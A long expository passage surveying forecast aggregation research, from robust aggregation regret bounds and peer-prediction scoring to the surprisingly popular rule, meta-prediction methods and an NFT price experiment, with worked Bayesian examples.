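In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018) consider an observer who has one probability from each of two experts and knows neither the prior nor how the experts' evidence arises. A rule's regret is the most by which its expected squared error can exceed that of an omniscient forecaster, who knows the prior, the experts' evidence and how it arises. Their approach, called robust aggregation, is to look for the rule with the smallest regret. They show that the difference in expected squared error equals the average squared gap between the rule's forecast and the omniscient forecaster's, so a regret of 0.0225 corresponds to a typical gap of 15 percentage points in the worst case.

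Always answering 50% guarantees a regret of at most 0.25, and without further assumptions no rule can guarantee less. Suppose an event happens if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, and each expert sees one coin. Both experts must say 50% whatever they see, although together they know the answer.

Much better guarantees are possible if one expert knows everything the other knows and more, even if the observer can't tell which expert that is. The linear pool then has a regret of 0.0625. In its worst case, one expert knows nothing and says 50%, while the other knows the outcome and says 0% or 100%, so the average is always 25 points off. Arieli and colleagues weight each forecast p by 1/(p(1−p)), which favours forecasts close to 0 or 1, and use the square roots of these weights when the forecasts are more than 40 points apart. This reduces the regret to 0.0225, and they prove that no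 rule can do better.

If the two experts are conditionally independent, the observer lacks only the prior. Arieli and colleagues use the average of the two forecasts as a guess at the prior and put it into the Bayesian formula. This rule has a regret of 0.0260. Adjusting the guess slightly reduces the regret to 0.0250, and they prove that no rule can get below 0.0225.

In *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) nearly reached that limit. They treat the problem as a game in which the observer chooses a rule and an opponent chooses the situation where that rule does worst. Their algorithm simulates many rounds of this game. In each round, it shifts the opponent towards the situations that cause the most regret and finds the observer's best reply. The resulting rule has a regret of 0.0226. It differs from earlier rules mainly when both experts are close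 to certain. If both say 90%, for example, it gives a more extreme answer than the earlier rules, which is consistent with the tournament evidence for extremizing.

These results assume that the experts' evidence concerns the outcome itself, so enough evidence would reveal it. Chen and colleagues instead assume that the evidence concerns which of two underlying conditions holds, such as two states of the atmosphere. The condition makes rain more or less likely without deciding it, and the observer doesn't know how likely each condition is or how likely rain is under each. Chen and colleagues propose multiplying each expert's log-odds by 0.585 and adding the results, which for two experts is the logarithmic pool with its log-odds multiplied by 1.17. Two forecasts of 70% become 73%. In this harder setting, their rule has a regret of 0.0255, compared with 0.0303 for the adjusted rule of Arieli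 and colleagues, and no rule can get below 0.0234. With a different multiplier, Chen and colleagues' rule also achieves a regret of 0.0226 in the original setting.

The progress since 2018 is small in practice. Reducing the regret from 0.0260 to 0.0226 narrows the typical worst-case gap from about 16 percentage points to 15. In the original setting, an observer who knew the prior could use the Bayesian formula and have no regret. A tournament organiser may therefore gain more by finding out how often similar events have happened than by refining the rule.

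Adding experts does not remove the need for a prior. Arieli and colleagues prove that as the number of conditionally independent experts grows, the lowest regret any rule can guarantee approaches 0.25, because different priors can make the same spread of forecasts fit either outcome (the Philadelphia example in the next section relies on this). Each added expert helps the omniscient forecaster but does not improve the observer's worst case. Their lower bound on the regret is 0.25 − 3√(log n / n), which is below zero until there are about a thousand experts, so this result does not limit what an observer can do with a hundred.

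### Finding good forecasters before any question resolves

Once enough questions have resolved, an organiser can learn from the outcomes how to combine forecasts. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (Lin and Chen, 2023) calculates how many past questions this takes. If the forecasters' evidence can be dependent in any way, the number grows exponentially with the number of forecasters. For example, when each forecaster sees one of five possible signals, each additional forecaster multiplies the minimum by about five. If the forecasters' signals are independent given the outcome, the number of questions does not depend on the number of forecasters, because the organiser only has to learn the event's prior probability.

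This may help explain the forecast combination puzzle, the finding that the plain average often beats more sophisticated methods that learn from data. Lin and Chen list several well-known studies that had between 24 and 100 past questions, far too few to learn how the errors of a large group's members depend on each other. They add that past geopolitical events may differ too much from future ones to be a good guide.

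Wang and colleagues score forecasters before any question has resolved, using only how their forecasts relate to other people's. They borrow the scores from peer prediction, a family of methods for rewarding honest reports when nobody can check the answers. One of these scores treats a 70% forecast as 70% of a "yes" vote and 30% of a "no" vote. For two forecasters, it then calculates

share(yes, yes) × share(no, no) − share(yes, no) × share(no, yes)

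averaged over the questions that both have answered. This is the covariance between their votes, which the method for ranking witnesses also used. It is zero if they agree only as often as chance would produce, so a person who says 10% to everything gets no credit for agreeing with others that most events won't happen. The score multiplies the covariances from two separate batches of questions. Forecasters whose answers are reliably opposite to everyone else's can therefore score well too, and Wang and colleagues have to assume that people do better than chance.

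On each question, they then average the forecasts of the top-scoring 10% of forecasters, or of the top ten people if that is more. With the covariance score, this selected group had an average Brier score of 0.041 on the Good Judgment sets, the same as the extremized pool. On the MIT sets, where extremizing made forecasts less accurate, the group scored 0.160, compared with 0.205 for the linear pool. Four other peer scores gave similar results. Extremizing the selected group's forecasts did not clearly help, and it made the results less consistent from set to set.

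The method helped little on the Hybrid Forecasting Competition sets, where the selected group scored 0.088 and the linear pool 0.090. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants there made too few forecasts, fewer than 40 each on average, for the scores to be reliable. The selected group did worse than the linear pool on one of the MIT sets, where the majority was right 62% of the time, scoring 0.268 compared with 0.237.

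The peer scores assume conditional independence, so a shared bias can raise the scores of the forecasters who have it. Wang and colleagues warn against using them when forecasters talk to each other first, or when the forecasters are computer models trained on similar data.

### How large the crowd's advantage is

Part of a crowd's advantage comes from arithmetic. For any question, the average squared error of the individual forecasts equals the squared error of the linear pool plus the variance of the forecasts. Suppose three people say 50%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The pool's forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, and the variance is the other 0.027. Unless everyone gives the same forecast, the linear pool therefore always has a lower squared error than its members do on average. This is true even if nobody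 knows anything about the question, but the pool need not beat its best members.

Across the 14 sets that Wang and colleagues studied, the average forecaster had a Brier score of about 0.22. The linear pool of everyone's forecasts scored 0.145, about a third less error. The forecasters in the top 5% by peer score had individual scores of about 0.15, so the whole crowd's pool did about as well as a typical member of this group. Averaging only these top forecasters' forecasts gave a score of 0.111, about half the average forecaster's error.

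These averages hide large differences between sets. On the Good Judgment questions, the linear pool was far better than a guess of 50%, and either extremizing or selecting forecasters halved its error. On four of the seven MIT sets, the linear pool scored between 0.22 and 0.24, barely better than answering 50% every time.

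## The Philadelphia question and the surprisingly popular answer

Philadelphia is the largest city in Pennsylvania, but Harrisburg is the state capital. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital, and most wrongly said yes. Prelec and colleagues suggest that most people recall only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in Pennsylvania, while the minority who say no probably also know about Harrisburg. The question comes from the MIT sets on which extremizing made forecasts worse.

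Most people also say that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and they are right. An observer who knows no American geography sees a majority for "yes" on both questions and can't tell which majority to trust. In a group of 33 people from MIT, those who said yes and those who said no were about equally confident, so weighting the votes by confidence still gives the wrong answer for Philadelphia.

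### Two questions with the same votes and confidences

Prelec and colleagues prove that no formula based on votes and confidences can always work, even with unlimited respondents who reason perfectly. In their model, everyone knows the prior and knows how common "yes" votes would be if the answer were yes and if it were no. Each person then receives a private signal, updates the prior by Bayes' rule, and votes for the answer that now seems more likely. Their example uses these numbers:

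| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of yes | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share voting yes if yes is right | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share voting yes if no is right | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Right answer | no | yes |
| Share who actually vote yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |

For Philadelphia, the prior odds of yes are 7 to 5. A signal that leads to a "yes" vote has a likelihood ratio of (20/21)/(2/3) = 10/7, which raises the odds to 2 to 1, so a yes voter is 2/3 confident. A signal that leads to a "no" vote has a ratio of (1/21)/(1/3) = 1/7, which lowers the odds of yes to 1 to 5, so a no voter is 5/6 confident.

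For Columbia, the prior odds of yes are 1 to 2. The two likelihood ratios are 4 and 2/5, which again give odds of 2 to 1 and 1 to 5. On both questions, two-thirds of people therefore vote yes with a confidence of 2/3, and one-third vote no with a confidence of 5/6. The right answers differ, so any formula that uses only votes and confidences must get one question wrong.

Prelec and colleagues show how to construct, for any set of votes and confidences, a situation in which any chosen answer is right, as long as nobody has ruled that answer out completely. They divide each group's share of the crowd by the probability that the group gives to the chosen answer, and scale the results to add up to 1. This gives the share of people expected to join each group before anyone knew the truth, and the prior follows from these shares. If the chosen answer is yes, yes voters get (2/3)/(2/3) = 1 and no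 voters get (1/3)/(1/6) = 2. The expected shares are therefore 1/3 and 2/3, and the prior for yes is 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 1/3, as in the Columbia example. If the chosen answer is no, the same steps give the Philadelphia example.

The observer doesn't know the prior. If she knew that it was 7/12 for Philadelphia, she could use the confidences to work out the likelihood ratios, which are 10/7 for a yes vote and 1/7 for a no vote. Only one pair of yes-vote rates fits these ratios, 20/21 if yes is right and 2/3 if no is right. Since two-thirds of people voted yes, the answer must be no.

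### Asking people to predict the vote

Prelec and colleagues get the missing information by asking each person to predict what percentage of people will vote yes (a second-order belief). They then choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted on average, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

A yes voter on the Philadelphia question thinks there is a 2/3 chance that 20/21 of people will vote yes and a 1/3 chance that only 2/3 will, so they predict a yes vote of 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 86%. A no voter predicts 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 71%. There are twice as many yes voters as no voters, so the average prediction is 81%. Only 67% vote yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

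On the Columbia question, yes voters predict that 50% will vote yes and no voters predict 25%, so the average prediction across all voters is 42%. The actual share is again 67%, so this time "yes" is surprisingly popular. The rule gets both questions right, although the votes and confidences are the same on each.

Real respondents' predictions show a similar pattern. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) illustrates the rule with Prelec and colleagues' data on whether Seattle is the capital of Washington. Seattle is not the capital, but 68% of people said it was. On average, respondents predicted that 89% would say yes, partly because many of those who correctly said no expected fewer than 10% of people to agree with them.

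### Why it works with two answers

Let a be the share of people who vote for the right answer, and b the share who would have voted for it if it had been wrong. The proof begins by showing that a is larger than b. People vote for an answer when their evidence makes it likely enough, so those who vote for it assign it, on average, a probability above its prior. Learning that someone voted for an answer should therefore raise its probability. By Bayes' rule, this is possible only if votes for that answer are more common when it is right than when it is wrong.

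Now take a person who gives the right answer a probability of c. That person's prediction of its share of the vote is an average of a and b, weighted by belief:

prediction = c × a + (1 − c) × b

The prediction therefore falls short of the actual share by

a − prediction = (1 − c) × (a − b)

This is never negative, and it is zero only for someone who is certain of the right answer. So unless everyone is certain of it, the average prediction for the right answer is too low. With only two answers, the average prediction for the wrong one is too high by the same amount. On the Philadelphia question, a − b is 1/3 − 1/21 = 2/7 and the average of 1 − c is 1/2, so the crowd underestimates the "no" vote by 1/7, or about 14 percentage points.

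Condorcet's theorem requires people to be right more than half the time whichever answer is true. The surprisingly popular rule only needs votes for an answer to be more common when that answer is right than when it is wrong. In an example from *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, 80% of people receive a signal favouring A if A is true, and 70% receive it if B is true. A majority vote gives A in both cases, while the surprisingly popular rule gives the right answer in both.

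When a question has more than two possible answers, several can get more votes than predicted, so the method needs the changes described in the next section. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method to ranking items. McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, extends it to open-ended questions by asking people to predict the most common answers. A later section covers its use with language models.

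### What respondents need to know

The proof assumes that respondents share a prior, know how people would vote if either answer were right, and have signals that are independent given the truth. It also assumes that the crowd is so large that chance doesn't affect the vote shares.

Respondents must also be honest, because asking for predictions doesn't remove the relabelling ambiguity. If everyone swapped "yes" and "no" in both their votes and their predictions, the rule would give the wrong answer every time.

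Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, doubt that people literally reason this way. They write that a prior belief formed before considering one's own opinion "probably has little psychological reality", and that people who give the same answer often make very different predictions. But there is good evidence that people's own opinions affect what they expect of others. In one well-known experiment, researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those who agreed predicted that 61% of other students would do the same, while those who refused predicted 30%. Psychologists called this the false consensus effect and treated it as a bias. Robyn Dawes later argued that it can be rational, because a person's own opinion is a sample of one from the population.

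The rule can also work when people predict in some simpler ways. Suppose people assume their own answer is right and predict the vote accordingly. On the Philadelphia question, yes voters then predict that 95% will vote yes, and no voters predict 67%. The average prediction is 86%, still well above the actual 67%.

People who find the task too hard may guess 50%. Prelec and colleagues point out that such guesses move the result towards that of a majority vote. If half of the yes voters and half of the no voters on the Philadelphia question did this, the average prediction would fall from 81% to about 65%, just below the actual share of yes votes, and the rule would wrongly choose "yes".

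A more serious problem arises when a minority shares a false belief that it thinks few others know about. Suppose a hoax persuades 30% of people that Columbia is not the capital of South Carolina, and they expect 80% of people to say it is. The other 70% have never heard of the hoax and expect 90% to say Columbia is the capital. The average prediction is 87%, but only 70% vote yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular and wrong. The same hoax misled everyone who voted no, so their signals are not independent given the truth. From the votes and predictions alone, an observer can't distinguish them from people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania.

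### 490 questions

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule in seven studies with 490 questions in total. In three of the studies, groups of students and other members of MIT and Princeton judged whether the largest city in each of the 50 US states was its capital, which is true for only 17 states. In another, 39 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, answered 80 general-knowledge questions. In the remaining studies, 25 dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were benign or malignant, and a group of art professionals and a group of MIT students each estimated the prices of 90 modern artworks.

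Overall, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the questions where people gave their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. It made 22.2% fewer than a method that chooses the answer whose supporters are more confident on average, but this last difference was not statistically significant.

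The improvement was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, even though Prelec and colleagues had chosen the general-knowledge questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them. The likely reason is that people predicted a nearly even split. Their average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the general-knowledge questions, compared with 22% of the questions in the other studies. If people predict that 60% will vote yes, the rule can overturn a "yes" majority only if it is smaller than 60%. A person who knows that Harrisburg is the capital can easily guess why others would choose Philadelphia, but it may be harder to guess what others think about the official language of Mozambique.

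The art studies show how the rule corrects for a prior that everyone shares. Most artworks sell for less than $30,000, so people who don't recognise a work sensibly guess it is cheap. A majority vote counts this shared prior once for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of professionals said so only 10% of the time. Because people expected few votes for the higher price, the surprisingly popular rule needed only about 25% of the votes to classify a work as expensive, and the bias towards low prices disappeared.

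Even when its assumptions hold, the rule's advantage can be hard to detect. Prelec and colleagues simulated ideal respondents who were each right 75% of the time. A majority vote was right 86% of the time, and the surprisingly popular rule was almost always right in large crowds. But in simulated studies with 50 questions and 30 people, the difference was statistically significant only about 40% of the time.

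### Paying for honest answers

A respondent who wants a certain answer to win could cheat by predicting that it will get very few votes. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people according to the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that Prelec published in 2004. It gives each answer a score of

log(share who gave the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

The score is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted and negative if it is less common. The full method also rewards accurate predictions.

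This encourages honesty because people expect their own opinion to be more common than others predict. With natural logarithms and the ideal Philadelphia respondents, a person who believes the answer is yes can expect a score of about 0.01 for saying yes and −0.55 for saying no. A person who believes the answer is no can expect 0.32 for saying no and −0.14 for saying yes. Both do best by answering honestly, even though one of them is wrong. If the payments rewarded agreement instead, the no voter would have a reason to join the majority.

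These calculations assume that everyone else is honest. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that other equilibria exist, meaning patterns of answers in which nobody gains by changing their own.

Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum on questions where they could detect false answers. In one experiment, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised, but 24 of these were fakes. Some participants were told that a new scoring method rewarded honesty and that the third of people with the highest scores would get $25. For the others, the winners of the $25 were chosen at random. The truth-serum group claimed to recognise fewer of the fakes and about as many of the real items, even when participants also received 10 cents for every item they said they recognised.

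The truth-serum group had been told that honesty paid, and that alone could explain the result. But in another experiment, people received the payments with no explanation, and they claimed to recognise fewer fakes as the survey went on. Weaver and Prelec suggest that they learned from their scores. The method also worked better than asking people to sign an oath to tell the truth.

Neither the truth serum nor the surprisingly popular rule requires anyone to learn the right answer later. The blog post *Surprising Popularity* calls this a big advantage over prediction markets, which can pay traders only once the outcome is known. But if nobody learns the right answer, a failure of either method may go unnoticed.

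### Forecasting games and elections

Lee and colleagues tested whether the rule could predict future events, using the 256 games of the 2017 National Football League (NFL) season. Each week they recruited 100 people online and concentrated on the roughly 18 who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable" about the sport.

Lee and colleagues first reported that the rule predicted 174 games correctly, slightly more than the 172.5 for a majority vote of the same people (a tie counted as half). After the researcher Marcellin Martinie alerted them to errors, they published a correction that reduced the rule's total to 170, slightly below the majority's. The rule did much worse when they included everyone they had recruited.

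In one game, only 22% of the self-rated experts expected the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but the average prediction of that share was 20%. The rule therefore chose the Browns, and the Steelers won. The rule can go wrong in this way because it ignores the size of the gap, and a gap of two percentage points in a group this small could easily be due to chance.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues ran three more tests in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (2020). They asked students about football games, online workers about the 2018 US midterm elections, and mostly well-informed fans about basketball games. They used quizzes to identify people who knew the subject well. The table shows the share of outcomes that each method predicted correctly, with forecasts from the statistics website FiveThirtyEight for comparison.

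| | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| 216 football games, best quiz scores | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 election races, everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| 110 election races, best quiz scores | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games, everyone | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

Among knowledgeable people, the rule did only slightly better than the majority. For football, the advantage was two and a half games out of 216. People who merely claimed to be experts were a poor choice for the election forecasts. In this group, the rule was right for only 71.8% of races, compared with 77.3% for a majority vote.

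Rutchick and colleagues suggest that experts are better at judging what other people will think. But even with experts, the rule can at best find the answer that the crowd's evidence supports, and before a close game that evidence may favour the eventual loser. Prelec and colleagues recommend making this limit explicit in the question, for example by asking whether an event is more likely than not "given current evidence".

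### Finding the people who know

The surprisingly popular rule chooses an answer, but predictions about others can also show which people are better informed. Prelec and colleagues derive a score for the supporters of each answer k:

score = share who vote k × Σᵢ (share for i that k voters predict / share for k that i voters predict)

The sum runs over all answers i, including k. On the Philadelphia question, yes voters predict that 1/7 of people will vote no, and no voters predict that 5/7 will vote yes. The score for yes voters is 2/3 × (1 + (1/7)/(5/7)) = 0.8, and for no voters it is 1/3 × (1 + (5/7)/(1/7)) = 2. The scores are proportional to the probability that each group gives to the right answer. No voters therefore give it 2.5 times as much probability as yes voters do, which agrees with their actual figures of 5/6 and 1/3. The observer can calculate this ratio without knowing which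 answer is right.

The formula works because the predictions reveal the vote shares everyone expected before seeing their own signals. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two groups' predictions about each other equals the ratio of those expected shares. The sum is therefore 1 divided by the share that people initially expected to vote k. People initially expected 1/6 of the votes to be "no", and the actual share was twice that.

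Other methods use probabilities instead of votes. Each person gives the probability that a statement is true and a meta-prediction, which is an estimate of the average probability that other people will give. On both ideal questions above, the average probability of yes is exactly 50%, so averaging can't settle either of them. The average meta-prediction, however, is 57% for Philadelphia and 37.5% for Columbia.

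Palley and Soll's minimal pivoting method moves the average probability away from the average meta-prediction by the gap between them. This gives 43% for Philadelphia and 62.5% for Columbia. Both are on the correct side of 50%, though not by much.

*Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) instead weights each person by the gap between their own probability and their meta-prediction. People with little private evidence expect others to think much as they do, so they get little weight. In the ideal Philadelphia example, yes voters give a probability of 67% and expect an average of 60%, while no voters give 17% and expect 52%. Each no voter therefore counts five times as much as each yes voter, and the weighted average is 31%. The paper then extremizes this average by multiplying its log-odds by 2.5, which gives 12%.

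They tested this on 500 true-or-false statements from school science, using answers from 459 people who each judged 100 of them. The method's Brier score was 0.066 lower than that of the plain average, 0.034 lower than that of minimal pivoting with the same extremizing, and 0.050 lower than that of Satopää and colleagues' model, which estimates how much information forecasters share. Large gaps can also come from people who are mistaken about the statement or about the crowd, so the method doesn't guarantee a better forecast for every question. *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022) develops a version of the surprisingly popular rule that uses probabilities instead of votes. It outperformed the original on a set of 500 problems, and people who were right more often on similar problems had more influence on its answers.

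The accuracy of a person's meta-predictions may also be a sign of knowledge. *Whose data can we trust* uses it to find credible respondents in surveys. *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy* (Zhang, Jahani and colleagues, 2025) uses it to choose between answers. The method divides people into those who think a statement is true and those who think it is false, and chooses the answer of the group whose average meta-prediction is closer to the crowd's actual average. In the paper's example, two people think a statement is false and expect an average probability of 55%, while four think it is true and expect 75%. The actual average is 60%, so the method chooses "false".

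With ideal respondents, this follows from the proof of the surprisingly popular rule. The error in a person's prediction is (1 − c) × (a − b), so people who give the right answer more probability make smaller errors. Zhang and colleagues prove, without assuming ideal respondents, that their method chooses the right answer whenever the people who are right also predict the crowd better. Assuming this condition is close to assuming the conclusion, so the method's value depends on how often the condition holds in practice.

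They tested it on Wilkening and colleagues' data, which include new answers from 89 people to the 50 questions about state capitals:

| Method | Errors on 50 state capitals | Errors on 500 science statements |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 24 | 114 |
| Average probability | 23 | 126 |
| More confident group | 11 | 90 |
| Minimal pivoting | 5 | 103 |
| Surprisingly popular | 7 | 81 |
| Group with better meta-predictions | 2 | 79 |

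The surprisingly popular rule again did far better than a majority vote on state capitals, making 71% fewer errors. It made 29% fewer on the science statements. Zhang and colleagues' method had a clear lead only on state capitals, where people who know the answer can easily foresee the common mistake. On harder science statements, being right was less closely linked to predicting the crowd's answers. For the 100 statements from the last two years of school, a majority vote made 32 errors, the surprisingly popular rule 27, and Zhang and colleagues' method 25.

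## Predicting NFT prices from beliefs about the average belief

The surprisingly popular rule is guaranteed to work only when a question has two possible answers. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2026) presents a method for any finite number of answers, called Population-Mean-Based Aggregation (PMBA). An observer asks everyone how probable each answer is. She also asks at least as many people as there are possible answers to estimate the crowd's average belief. From these estimates, called meta-predictions, she calculates what the average belief would be if each answer were true, then picks the answer whose calculated average is closest to the crowd's actual average.

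### Two equations for Philadelphia

Let A be the average belief that Philadelphia is the capital if it really is, and B the average belief if it is not. The observer knows neither number. But a person's meta-prediction, like a prediction of the vote, should be an average of the two, weighted by belief. For someone who thinks "yes" has probability p:

meta-prediction = p × A + (1 − p) × B

This is an instance of the law of iterated expectations. The formula is simple because, in a large crowd with independent evidence, a person's own evidence adds no information about the average belief once the answer is known.

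In the ideal Philadelphia example, yes voters put the probability of "yes" at 2/3 and no voters put it at 1/6. Their meta-predictions are 0.595 and 0.524, so the observer has two equations:

2/3 × A + 1/3 × B = 0.595

1/6 × A + 5/6 × B = 0.524

Subtracting the second from the first gives ½ × (A − B) = 0.071, and solving gives A = 0.643 and B = 0.500. The actual average is 0.500, which matches B, so Philadelphia is not the capital.

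On the Columbia question, the same beliefs come with meta-predictions of 0.417 and 0.292. The equations then give an average of 0.500 if Columbia is the capital and 0.250 if it is not. The actual average is again 0.500, so this time the answer is yes.

Most people only need to vote, as long as two people who disagree also state their probabilities and predict the vote. With the Philadelphia voters' predictions of 86% and 71%, the equations give a yes vote of 95% if the answer is yes and 67% if it is no. Prelec and colleagues assumed these vote shares in their example, but the observer didn't know them.

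With L possible answers, each meta-prediction is a weighted average of L unknown numbers, so the observer needs L people. Chen and colleagues give an example with three answers that shows why this is worth the trouble. When the first answer is right, the crowd's average beliefs in the three answers are 43.1%, 27.4% and 29.5%, and its average meta-predictions are 43.0%, 27.1% and 29.9%. The second answer exceeds its prediction by the most, so a surprisingly popular rule that uses average beliefs would wrongly choose it. PMBA compares the whole set of averages with the three sets that the equations produce:

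| If the right answer is | Average belief in the first | In the second | In the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 43.1% | 27.4% | 29.5% |
| The second | 43.6% | 41.9% | 14.5% |
| The third | 42.3% | 13.0% | 44.7% |

The actual averages match the first row.

### What the equations assume

Given the true answer, each person's evidence must be nearly independent of almost everyone else's. Small groups of friends can share information, but the whole crowd cannot rely on the same few sources. Chen and colleagues consider this condition reasonable for product reviews, which reflect individual experience, but not for political beliefs that everyone takes from the same few noisy news outlets.

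Different answers must also produce different average beliefs, or the observer could not tell which answer is true. People's beliefs must vary enough for the equations to have a single solution. If there are two possible answers, any two people who disagree are enough. If there are three, the observer needs three people, and no person's belief can be a mixture of the other two people's beliefs.

The Columbia hoax from the previous section, which misled 30% of people, violates the limit on correlation. Suppose believers in the hoax give "yes" a probability of 10% and everyone else gives it 90%. Believers expected a yes vote of 80% and everyone else expected 90%, so the equations imply a yes vote of 91% if Columbia is the capital and 79% if it is not. The actual vote is 70%, so PMBA wrongly chooses "no". But 70% is well below both figures, so an observer could suspect that something is wrong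 with the assumptions. The surprisingly popular rule gives no such warning, because it uses only the direction of the surprise.

### Fitting a line to everyone's answers

Two people are enough only if they make no mistakes in their meta-predictions. In practice people round, guess and misunderstand, so Chen and colleagues recommend asking everyone and fitting a linear regression. With two answers, the observer plots each person's meta-prediction against their own belief and draws the best-fitting straight line. The line's height at a belief of 100% is the estimate of A, and its height at 0% is the estimate of B. With more than two answers, the line becomes a flat surface with one corner for each answer.

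The estimates improve with the square root of the number of people, but they are worse when reports are noisy or when most people hold similar beliefs. Chen and colleagues derive a crowd size that guarantees the right answer with a chosen probability, though it can be far larger than necessary. For the Philadelphia question, with typical errors of ten percentage points in the meta-predictions, their formula requires about 210,000 people for a 95% guarantee. A direct calculation for this question suggests about 50 would be enough.

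Random errors cancel in a large crowd, but shared ones don't. Let a be the average error in what people think the average belief would be if the answer is yes, and b the same error if the answer is no. Chen and colleagues prove that a large crowd still gives the right answer if

|a| + |b| < |A − B|

On the Philadelphia question, the right-hand side is 14.3 percentage points. If everyone's meta-prediction is 5 points too low, the estimates become 59.3% and 45%, and the actual average of 50% is still closer to the "no" estimate. If everyone is 10 points too low, the estimates become 54.3% and 40%, and the method wrongly chooses "yes". If everyone is 10 points too high, the method still chooses "no", since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

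The proof also assumes that people interpret their own evidence correctly, and that their errors in estimating the crowd's beliefs are unrelated to each other and to their own beliefs. A misleading opinion poll that everyone has read could produce a large shared error. The false consensus effect could too, if people expect more others to agree with them than their evidence justifies.

A very small group poses a different problem, because its average belief may be far from what either answer would normally produce. Chen and colleagues show that asking people what they believe about each other's beliefs, and about those beliefs in turn, is not always enough to solve this, however many layers of belief the observer chooses to ask about. In their example, one person puts the probability of an event at 2/3 and another puts it at 1/3. Their combined evidence justifies a probability of 50% in one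 situation and rules the event out in another, yet both people would answer all the observer's questions the same way in both situations.

### The experiment

Chen and colleagues tested PMBA on the prices of NFTs (non-fungible tokens), unique digital assets, such as artworks, whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain. They recruited participants through the National University of Singapore and kept the responses of 199 people. Each participant saw 10 NFTs chosen at random from a set of 20, so about 100 people judged each one. For each NFT, participants divided 100% among four price ranges in Singapore dollars: up to 250, 250 to 7,500, 7,500 to 21,500, and above 21,500. They then predicted the group's average division. Everyone received a fixed 7 dollars, regardless of accuracy.

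Noise in people's stated beliefs tends to flatten the regression line. To reduce this problem, Chen and colleagues gave participants six quiz questions about NFTs, such as what "minting" means. They predicted each person's beliefs from the quiz answers and used these predicted beliefs in the regression, a technique called instrumental variables. This technique requires that knowledge of NFTs affect meta-predictions only through a person's own beliefs about the price. That is doubtful, because someone who knows the market may also have a better idea of what less informed people will think.

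In the table, an error of 1 means that a method's answer was one range away from the right one. The last two rows are simple comparisons calculated from the true prices.

| Method | Average error | Right range, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| PMBA | 1.25 | 5 |
| Range with the highest average belief | 1.50 | 3 |
| Range with the highest average meta-prediction | 1.40 | 5 |
| A range picked at random (expected result) | 1.20 | 5 |
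| Always "250 to 7,500" | 0.85 | 7 |

PMBA had a smaller average error than either form of majority vote. Its advantage over the highest average belief was statistically significant on one test (p = 0.048) but not on another (p = 0.094), and its advantage over the highest average meta-prediction was not significant. But PMBA did no better than picking ranges at random. Always choosing the second range would have done better, although an observer would need some idea of typical NFT prices to choose it in advance.

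To compare PMBA with the surprisingly popular rule, Chen and colleagues merged the four price ranges into two, below and above $7,500. PMBA was right for 12 of the 20 NFTs and the surprisingly popular rule for 10, but the difference was not significant. For 16 of the 20, the gap between the average belief and the average meta-prediction was also too small to be significant. Without the four most expensive NFTs, PMBA was right for 12 of 16 and the surprisingly popular rule for 7, a difference that Chen and colleagues report is significant. But PMBA got all four of the omitted NFTs wrong, and an observer who doesn't know the prices can't know which ones to leave out.

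The participants probably knew too little for any method to work well. On average, they gave a 69% chance that the price was below 7,500 dollars, both for NFTs that cost less than that and for those that cost more. If average beliefs barely change with the true price, PMBA has little basis for telling cheap NFTs from expensive ones. One picture from the well-known CryptoPunk collection was worth about 98,500 dollars, but participants gave it a 77% chance of being worth less than 7,500 dollars, and PMBA placed it below 250 dollars.

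The results also depended heavily on the details of the regression. Without the quiz adjustment, the average error was still 1.25, but PMBA's predicted range changed for 12 of the 20 NFTs. Keeping the adjustment and forcing every estimated average belief to lie between 0% and 100% reduced the average error to 1.00. With only 20 NFTs, such differences could easily be due to chance.

### Recovering the prior as well

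Libgober (2023) also uses regression in *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, but aims to recover the prior and how often each kind of evidence occurs under each answer. People state their own beliefs and predict what share of the crowd holds each possible belief. On the Philadelphia question, regressing the predicted share of yes voters on people's own beliefs gives the 95% and 67% found above.

The prior then follows from the fact that rational people cannot expect evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction. If the prior for "yes" is p, the average belief will be 0.643 with probability p and 0.500 otherwise, and these must average out to p:

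p = 0.643 × p + 0.500 × (1 − p)

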